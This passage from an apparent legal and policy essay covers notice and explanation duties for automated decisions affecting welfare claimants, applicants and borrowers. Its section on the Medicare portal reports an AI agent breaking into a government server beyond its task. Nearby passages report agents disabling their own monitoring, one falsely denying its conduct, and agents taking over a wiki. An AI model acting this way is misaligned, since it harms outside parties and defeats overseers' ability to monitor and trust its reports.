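Colorado's second notice, which follows an adverse outcome, avoids this problem. According to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), the notice must explain in plain language the decision and the system's part in it, and give a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data behind the outcome. But the notice can come up to 30 days after the outcome, which is a long time for someone living on food assistance. Federal food-assistance rules generally require at least ten days' warning before a cut, though that warning need not mention AI.

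People can do more with a pre-use notice in California than in Colorado. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Californians can opt out of the technology and can ask how a business used it, whatever the outcome, while Coloradans get their rights only after a bad outcome. California's opt-out has exceptions, but it lets people who read the notice refuse the technology. A Colorado job applicant who reads that an employer uses automated screening can only accept it or not apply.

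### Individual notices and privacy policies

In Australia, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially contribute to. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the rule can cover even a spreadsheet with automated formulas. The rule creates no general right to human review, and organisations do not have to write to the people concerned.

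The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* goes further, advising Australian government agencies to notify people individually when an AI system materially influences an action with a legal or significant effect on them. The notice should go out before or at the time of the action, mention the AI system and explain how to challenge the outcome. It should not be "complex, lengthy, legalistic or vague". This guidance is close to what the claimant needs but, unlike the weaker duty about privacy policies, it is advice rather than law.

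A general statement is still useful. Services Australia, which pays most Australian benefits, sets out its approach in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* and commits to a review at least once a year. A journalist or a welfare charity can compare successive versions and ask why a system has been added or removed.

Hardly anyone else reads such documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

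This finding is strong evidence against treating a privacy policy as a way of informing individuals, but weaker evidence against individual notices. The volunteers wanted to join a network and the policy delayed them, whereas a person whose rent money has not arrived has good reason to read a short letter about it. The finding also counts against Colorado's pre-use notice when an employer supplies it as a link on a job posting.

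### Warning a suspected fraudster

Notice can also defeat the purpose of an investigation. If a welfare office tells a claimant that it is comparing her bank records with her declared income, and she has been hiding wages, she can switch to cash work before anyone checks. The law allows for this. Article 50(1) exempts crime detection, Colorado excludes fraud prevention, and California lets businesses leave out details that would weaken their defences against fraud. For law enforcement, Article 26(11) refers to an EU directive on police data, under which member states may delay, restrict or omit the information where that is necessary and proportionate.

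The concern does not justify keeping everything secret. An office can announce that it checks wages against tax records without revealing which patterns it treats as suspicious or whom it is investigating. Tax authorities do this routinely, and the announcement may deter some fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to flag people for fraud investigations. The government argued that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. The court nevertheless struck down the legislation as a breach of the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked and the government did not automatically tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report on them.

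When secrecy is necessary, a welfare office can delay the notice. Under American wiretapping law, investigators listen without warning, but a judge must normally ensure that the people named in the order learn of it within 90 days after it ends. The office could likewise wait until it closes an investigation or acts on it, whichever comes first, with someone outside the investigation approving any extension.

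Once the payment stops, there is little reason for secrecy, because a guilty claimant can already tell that something is wrong and an innocent claimant needs to know what happened. But Colorado's exclusion removes the duty permanently, even when the fraud check was wrong.

### What truthfulness adds

An office could send every notice on time and still mislead people. For example, its phone system might introduce itself as AI but, twenty minutes later, tell a confused caller who asks that she is speaking to a real person. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers who ask. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has no explicit rule about later questions, but a false denial would undo the disclosure it requires, so providers should test for such denials.

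What an AI system tells people also matters. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the application.

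In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot and awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one page of the website against another.

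The ruling binds no other court, and Moffatt had to prove reliance and loss, which was possible partly because of a screenshot. But it gives deployers good reason to doubt that a label such as "AI assistant, may make mistakes" will shift the risk to the customer. Moffatt's claim did not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person. Joseph Pintarich had relied on an automated letter in much the same way and lost, because his case depended on whether the tax office had made a decision, while Moffatt's depended on whether the airline had been careless in what it told a customer.

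An AI system can also give a false account of its own conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A deployer that bases its notices on an agent's own description of events may therefore unknowingly pass on a falsehood, and should check the description against other evidence.

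Misleading omissions are the hardest to police, because every sentence in a notice may be true. A welfare office might write, "After a review of your file, our team has stopped your payment." If a caseworker spent 96 seconds approving the system's recommendation, the sentence is true, but the claimant will picture a person reading her payslips. EU consumer law forbids traders to leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed choice, though it does not cover welfare offices. A similar test would work for them: an omission misleads if the missing fact would probably change what the person does next. A claimant who knew that software had matched her to someone else's wages would send her payslips, so leaving out that fact misleads her, but leaving out the software's version number does not.

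Truthfulness also rules out exaggerating the AI system's role. A manager who chooses to dismiss an employee but writes that "the system" made the decision has misled the employee.

### Notice after harm: the Medicare portal

Most of the rules above assume a relationship between the deployer and the affected person, but an AI agent can also harm people who have no connection with it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

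The agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare portal, broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

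The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", but Services Australia had to close a portal that researchers use. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's email mentioned that one of its models had got into the server and read files there, but officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

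Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI's recorded discovery and 29 after it. A deadline that runs from discovery, like the GDPR's 72 hours for reporting data breaches to regulators, could have removed most of the 29 days. To shorten the first 54, the law would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do to outsiders.

Existing notice rules fit the case badly. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but here that organisation was the victim and did not know what had happened. These laws also concern personal information, which the agent did not reach. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, but does not mention telling the people harmed.

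The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. The government intends to introduce mandatory reporting and a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

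Voluntary notice had already failed elsewhere. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A company in this position has a reason to delay notice, since the people it harmed often cannot trace the damage to its agent.

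A useful adverse-outcome notice to an outsider would state what the agent did and when, what it read or changed, and what the company has done about it. It would also have to reach someone who can act on it. Services Australia's tip-off inbox was checked daily, which is adequate for a stranger reporting a bug but not for a company reporting that its own agent broke in.

### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

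New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, makes it possible to test whether employers give notice when required to. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and may do so on their careers page.

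For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's rules define that narrowly. An employer whose recruiters also consider other factors may decide that it is exempt, without having to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An applicant or other outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law. A simple remedy would be to require every large employer to publish a statement, whether or not it thinks the law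 covers it.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. Relying on complaints works particularly badly for this duty, because an applicant who never received a notice usually does not know there was a tool to complain about.

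### How disclosure changes behaviour

Employers and sellers have a commercial reason not to disclose that an AI system is acting. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human staff. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who were told this cut the calls short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic.

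Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a game in which almost 700 people could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Software that passed as human won more cooperation than humans did. This advantage disappeared when players knew it was software, and they did not become more willing to cooperate with it even as it kept cooperating.

A fact that changes so many people's decisions is material to them, and hiding it means getting their agreement by leaving them mistaken. Disclosure may feed a prejudice and lead people to turn down good deals, since labelling the machines did not make them any worse. But people are free to refuse to deal with a machine for poor reasons, just as they are free to refuse to buy from a pushy salesman. Luo and colleagues found that fewer sales were lost when the chatbot disclosed itself later in the call, but the AI Act rules out that delay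 because it requires disclosure by the first interaction.

Across 13 experiments, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. Concealing AI use is also risky, because trust fell further when someone else exposed it.

However, disclosure does not reliably make people more cautious. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI, some with a label naming AI as the author. Most participants believed the label, but the labelled arguments shifted their views about as much as unlabelled ones did. Telling people that an AI system is acting therefore does not replace limits on what the system may do.

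All these experiments measured sales, cooperation, trust or persuasion, but what matters to claimants is whether notice helps them find and correct errors. A welfare office could test this cheaply. When it stops people's payments, it could send half of them its usual letter and the other half a letter that also discloses the AI system's role and the records it matched, then compare how many in each group challenge the outcome and win.

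## What written reasons must contain

A truthful notice tells a claimant that software played a part in a decision, but she also needs to know why the decision went against her. Suppose the food-assistance claimant applies to renew her benefits and the welfare office refuses. She earns $1,850 a month at a bakery, and the income limit for her household of three is $2,900. The office's software has added $1,400 that another woman with the same name earned at a warehouse, bringing the claimant's calculated income to $3,250.

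The office could explain the refusal in three ways. A *general account* describes how the system searches a wage database for each applicant, adds up what it finds and compares the total with the limit. A *case account* explains that this application failed because the software counted $1,400 from the warehouse. A *justification* is an argument that the outcome is right because the legislature reserved the benefit for households below the limit and this household is above it.

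An office can get one of these right and another wrong. It could describe its matching process accurately without telling any claimant whose wages it had counted. Here the wages are not the claimant's, so an accurate case account would show that the justification is false. A refusal can also be right even if the system reached it badly, for example if the claimant had savings that disqualified her and nobody had noticed. Written reasons must contain at least the case account, because their purpose is to state why this person got this outcome. Laws differ in how much more they require.

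### The refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on what explanations must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand this information when software alone makes a significant decision about them.

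Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It then went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that what the company had told her was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused, saying the company had done its duty, although the company had supplied nothing further. She appealed, and a Vienna court then had to decide exactly what information the company had to give her.

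That court appointed an expert, who drew up a long list of what CK should receive. It included the data the company had processed about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had apparently found that she could not afford €10 a month.

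The Court of Justice rejected the company's position but did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced for her. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she could understand which data it had used. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from this duty. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should be able to understand how the company used the data.

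Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, the Court held, because neither is concise and intelligible. The mistaken wages illustrate the problem. Suppose the welfare office's software decides whether two records belong to the same person by calculating:

**match score = 0.6N + 0.3B + 0.1A**

N, B and A measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the names, birth years and addresses agree. The software treats any score above 0.85 as a match. The claimant and the warehouse worker share a name and a birth year but not an address, so they score 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9. If the office sent the claimant only the formula, she would know the rule but not that it had matched her to a warehouse worker. She might have to search two million comparisons with other people's wage records for the one that mattered if the office sent her every step.

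The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, in which the company tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, the food-assistance claimant would learn that the office would have renewed her benefits if it had not counted the warehouse wages.

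A counterfactual can be worth giving even when the person cannot act on it. CK might have had less use for one, because the expert's examples of relevant data were date of birth, address and sex, and she could not change her age to get a phone contract. But if she learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have passed, she would have good grounds for a discrimination complaint.

The company's description of how it had assessed CK apparently did not match what it had done. The Court also said that if the two differed, she was entitled to see the actual assessment and to have the difference explained.

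### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally let a company refuse access to personal data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see, but it should not withhold everything.

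This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy, and allows compromises. For example, a judge could read the whole matching formula and tell the claimant that the software relied on names and birth years, while keeping the exact weights confidential.

The procedure is slow, however. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Hardly anyone will litigate that long over a €10 contract, so the ruling will help most people only if companies follow it when they first write to the person affected. It also applies only to decisions that are solely automated, although since *SCHUFA* these can include a score that someone else draws on strongly.

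### What other laws require

Most other laws also require a case account, but few require a justification.

| Rule | General account | Case account | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes: the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes: the data used and how they led to the result | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the system's role in the procedure | Yes: the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
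| US credit law | No | Yes: the specific principal reasons | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Partly: the system's role | Partly: a description of the decision | No |
| EU administrative law | No | Yes: the facts relied on | Partly: the legal basis and reasoning |
| French law on public bodies | Yes, on request | Yes: the facts relied on and, on request, the data and weights applied to the person | Partly: the legal grounds for many unfavourable decisions |

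Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It will probably matter most for decisions that humans make with a system's help, because the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions.

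The phrase "main elements" is vague. If a caseworker refuses an application because a system rated it high-risk, the office could disclose the rating and argue that it was the main element. The applicant would be no better informed, so a court ought to read the phrase as including whatever produced the rating. The deployer may not know what produced it unless the provider has built the system so that its output can be interpreted. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to do this, but the EU has postponed that article.

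American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. They cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so an applicant might learn that "length of residence" was a problem but not how many years the lender wanted.

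The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not simply pick the closest reason listed on a sample form. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would generally have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

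In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents, less than three months after the Court of Justice had rejected complexity as an excuse in Europe. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. But applicants can no longer cite a current statement from the regulator that vague reasons are unlawful, and lenders may now see less risk in giving them.

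Colorado's 30-day notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, but an employer could arguably comply by writing that it rejected an application after software ranked it 212th out of 240. The applicant would know what the software did but not what was wrong with the application. People can request the types and sources of data, which might give a clue.

EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whether or not they use software. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes this duty as a way for people to challenge decisions and for courts to review them. Under settled case law, an institution must explain its reasoning clearly enough for them to do so, but need not discuss every fact and legal point. It must normally give the reasons with the decision and cannot wait until someone sues.

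EU courts also treat whether an institution gave reasons as a separate question from whether those reasons were good. A letter refusing a claim because of wages from a warehouse job would satisfy the duty to give reasons even if the wages were someone else's, and the claimant could then use the letter to get the refusal overturned. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty is a useful starting point for AI-informed decisions but leaves several matters unclear. For instance, an official who followed a risk score might claim that citing the score is enough to give full reasons.

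France has the most detailed rules of those compared here. Since 1979, French public bodies have had to state the legal and factual grounds for many unfavourable decisions. A 2016 law added duties for individual decisions based on an algorithm, including those an official takes part in. On request, the public body must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation, and what operations it carried out. Legally protected secrets are exempt.

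In 2018 France's Constitutional Council went further, ruling that a public body that lets an algorithm decide alone must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that changes its own rules outside the body's control. This requirement applies before the algorithm is used, whereas in most of the other laws the duty to explain arises only after the decision.

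### Two letters about the same refusal

The welfare office could write to the claimant like this:

> We have refused your application to renew your food assistance. Our automated eligibility system assessed your circumstances using information from several sources and found that you do not meet the programme's requirements. You may appeal within 90 days.

Every sentence in the letter is true, and the letter discloses that software was used. The claimant can appeal, but she has to guess what to argue. She might send proof of her rent, her children's birth certificates and a doctor's letter, none of which is relevant to the warehouse wages. Many people in her position would assume the office knew something they did not, and give up.

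Now suppose the office writes this instead:

> We have refused your application to renew your food assistance because our records show a household income of $3,250 a month, which is above the $2,900 limit for a household of three. We counted the $1,850 you declared from Hillside Bakery and $1,400 from Northgate Warehousing that you did not declare. Our software found the Northgate wages in the state wage database and matched them to you by name and year of birth, although the addresses did not match. A caseworker approved the refusal without contacting Northgate. Without the Northgate wages, we would have renewed your assistance. If you have never worked there, you can call the number below and we will check with the employer. You may also appeal within 90 days. The income limit is in section 12 of the state food assistance rules, which reserve this help for households that cannot afford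 enough food.

The claimant can see the mistake in the second paragraph and correct it with a phone call. If the office does not believe her, she can base an appeal on the different address and the fact that no one checked with Northgate. A welfare lawyer who sees several such letters may notice that the software matches people too easily. If the wages were the claimant's, she could stop disputing them and plan around the limit, or campaign to raise it.

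The second letter need not take much more work to produce. The software already has the two employers, the amounts and the match results, so it can insert them into a template. The office would have to write the general sentences only once.

The sentence about what would have changed the outcome needs some care. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that such counterfactual explanations help people get what they want while giving the state more power over how they live. The person learns what to change but may not learn why it matters, or whether there was an easier option. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that advises parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

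The counterfactual in the letter above points to a mistake in the office's records, so the claimant does not have to change how she lives. If the wages were hers, the same technique would produce advice to earn $350 less a month. She might give up shifts, and later a promotion, to stay under a limit that a legislature could have designed to taper off gradually. Pamuk would prefer that governments justify whole systems to the public, using standards set through politics. That would be a good way to debate the limit, but the claimant would still need to know about Northgate.

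### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Some philosophers think people are morally entitled to explanations whatever the law provides. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), bases this right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, adapt their behaviour to them and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid, such as welfare offices. Vredenburgh holds that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden is tolerable.

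One of Vredenburgh's examples resembles the first letter. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they could no longer call a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. She also explains why evidence alone is not enough. Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs, heard from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known what to do with the information.

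Vredenburgh would limit costs by having institutions explain their rules at a high level and provide free experts, instead of reconstructing each decision. She points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which software spread people's annual income evenly over the year and wrongly flagged many with irregular earnings as having been overpaid benefits. Once the method was public, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

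That worked because the method was wrong and people knew when they had earned their money. In the claimant's case, though, the income limit may be sensible, and a high-level description of it would not mention Northgate. An expert provided free of charge could find the mistake with access to her file, and Vredenburgh accepts more personalised explanations where much is at stake. Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy therefore supports the second letter better than it supports her proposal for high-level rules.

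Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that power over other people must be exercised in the right way and by someone entitled to it, and that neither condition can be met in secret. He imagines a town whose computer appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, nobody can tell whether she is a constable, so the attempt to give her authority has failed.

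On this view, the office owes explanations mainly to the political community that authorises it, and only partly to the claimant. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the office is using its power properly. For the refusal, the explanation would include facts that neither letter mentions, such as who chose 0.85 as the match threshold and whether that person had authority to do so. The view also explains why taxpayers who have never claimed benefits have a legitimate complaint about a secret system.

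But Lazar requires only that explanations be available, often for the system as a whole, not that everyone receive one. An office could publish its matching rules, pass an inspection and still send the claimant the first letter. Lazar regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his own, and the refusal shows why both are needed.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that a right to explanation can be satisfied. It may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference in a complex system. People also often want a reason, and software may not have one. Taylor imagines someone who is refused a mortgage for lack of a long loan history. That factor might matter because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being rich, and the applicant needs to know which to judge whether the refusal was fair. Taylor also thinks the right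 would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

The first two objections have little force against the invented refusal. The formula has three inputs, the office can see which wages made the difference, and the reasons for the limit are the legislature's. The objections would be much stronger if the office had used a large neural network to predict which households were probably ineligible. Even then, the office could choose a system it can explain, as the French rules on wholly automated decisions in effect require. Giving reasons is not always a new burden either, since American lenders and French public bodies have given them for human decisions for decades.

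Examining outcomes would help improve the system. If an audit of 10,000 refusals found that 300 were wrong, the office would know its matching had a problem. But the claimant would not know that she was one of the 300 unless the office told her. Taylor grants that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's control over their own lives.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable choices elsewhere in public policy.

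The claimant's case is one of Karlan and Kugelberg's exceptions. How rare such cases are depends on the system, but a right can be worth having even if it helps only a minority, just as courts let every defendant see the evidence although many are guilty. Nobody knows in advance which refusals contain a mistake, so the office can reach the people affected only by giving reasons to everyone it refuses. The amount of work matters too, and here the office only has to fill in a template. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument against singling out automation is stronger, but it could equally be a reason to extend the duty to human decisions.

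Some philosophers argue that people need reasons for a decision but don't need to know how the software worked, because a justification serves every purpose for which people want transparency. Software often relies on proxies, such as a postcode that correlates with income, and knowing the proxy does not tell anyone whether the decision was right. These philosophers propose that a second AI system produce an argument for the first system's recommendation, even if the first system reached it in a different way. A person would then check the argument and decide.

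If the claimant were over the income limit, a justification might well be enough. She could check her income against the rule and would have little reason to care how the software reached its decision. Since she is under the limit, whether the justification helps her depends on which argument the second system produces. If it cites the Northgate wages, she can refute it. If it cites a missing signature, which would also justify a refusal, she will sign the form and reapply, and the software will count the same wages in the new application.

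For solely automated decisions, the GDPR requires an account of the procedure actually applied, so a justification cannot take its place. When a person makes the final decision, defenders of justification can reply that the stated ground is the real reason, as when a caseworker refuses an application because a signature is missing. That is fair if the caseworker has read the file and would have accepted a signed form, but a caseworker with 96 seconds for each case is more likely to approve whatever argument the software supplies.

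## Whether the stated reasons are true

A letter can contain everything the law requires and still give the wrong reason. A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the outcome, not merely plausible ones. The welfare office can report what its short wage-matching formula did, but many lenders and employers use models with far more inputs, whose workings are harder to read. Others use language models, which generate their own accounts of how they reached a result.

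### How programs explain a score

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and approves anyone scoring above 0.80. One applicant scores 0.78. Her file records two existing loans and an income of €2,100 a month. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines three common ways to explain such a score. All three use her application and repeated runs of the model, without looking inside it.

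A program finds a counterfactual explanation by changing items in the application, running the model again and keeping the version closest to the original that gets a different decision. The applicant scores 0.79 with an income of €2,200 and just over 0.80 with €2,300, so the output is "€2,300 would have sufficed". Anyone can check that statement by running the model once more. But somebody had to decide what "closest" means. Having one loan fewer might also have changed the result, and it is not obvious whether that is a smaller change than €200 of income.

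LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) gives each input a weight. It generates many slightly altered versions of the application, collects the model's score for each and fits a straight-line formula to the results. For this applicant, the weights might be +0.01 for every extra €100 of income and −0.03 for every extra loan. The formula approximates the model only near her case. At an income of €2,700, it would predict 0.84, while the model gives 0.83.

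Anchors produces a rule by looking for a few facts about the applicant that are enough to keep the decision the same when everything else varies. For example, the rule might be that the model refuses 96% of nearby applications with an income below €2,250 and at least two loans. That percentage is the rule's *precision*.

### What makes a decision correct

Freiesleben and colleagues judge whether such explanations help someone challenge a decision by separating the decision a lender made from two decisions it should have made.

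| Decision | What it depends on | When the lender approves |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | What the applicant will really do | She would repay |
| Epistemically correct | Her true data and the true probability of repayment for people with such data | That probability is above 0.80 |
| Actual | The data on file and the model's estimate | The estimate is above 0.80 |

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one. If a careful lender lends to 100 people who each have a 90% chance of repaying, about ten will default. Approving those ten was normatively incorrect, even though every approval was epistemically correct.

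"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own standards. An applicant might think 0.80 is too strict, or that a bank should not consider her postcode, but these definitions do not cover those complaints. This restriction helps in practice because few disputes reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument built on its own rules.

### Errors near the applicant's case

Explanations that clash with common sense often seem to expose a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. One applicant it refused had asked for a loan of 1,344 marks, and the counterfactual explanation was that the model would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower.

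That applicant would reasonably feel wronged, because the model approved a nearly identical but larger request. If common sense is right here, the model made a mistake about at least one of the two requests, but the mistake could be the approval. Suppose a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, and a model wrongly approves people whose true chance is 26%. Someone with a true chance of 20% would be correctly refused, even though a very similar person got a loan.

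Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and Anchors. Even when the common-sense rule is right, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases close to the applicant's. A conflict with a LIME explanation shows less, because the model's estimate may be off when every nearby decision is right. Common sense can also be wrong. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

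The argument is sound, but a related error can still matter. The model in the German example, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let overfit, was right for 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. A real lender who discovered this ought to stop using the model, even if nobody could yet say which refusals to reverse.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

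Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case: wrong data, disagreement between equally good models, and evidence that the lender ignored.

The simplest case is wrong data. "€2,300 would have sufficed" takes the applicant's recorded income of €2,100 as correct and tells her what to change, which researchers call *recourse*. But suppose she earns €2,700 and the lender has an old payslip on file. With the correct income, the same model gives her a score of 0.83, which qualifies her for the loan under the lender's own rule. Her new payslips prove her income, and rerunning the model proves that the error changed the decision. If she earned €2,200, the record would still be wrong, but she would score 0.79 and the refusal would stand.

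The formal version of this argument assumes that the model is correct. A lender could reject the conclusion by denying this assumption, but it would then have to explain why it relies on the model for everybody else. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to make such challenges possible by showing people the data used and letting them try a limited number of alternative inputs. Their list of data errors includes a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name, which is close to what happened to the food-assistance claimant.

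Disagreement between models is harder to use. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

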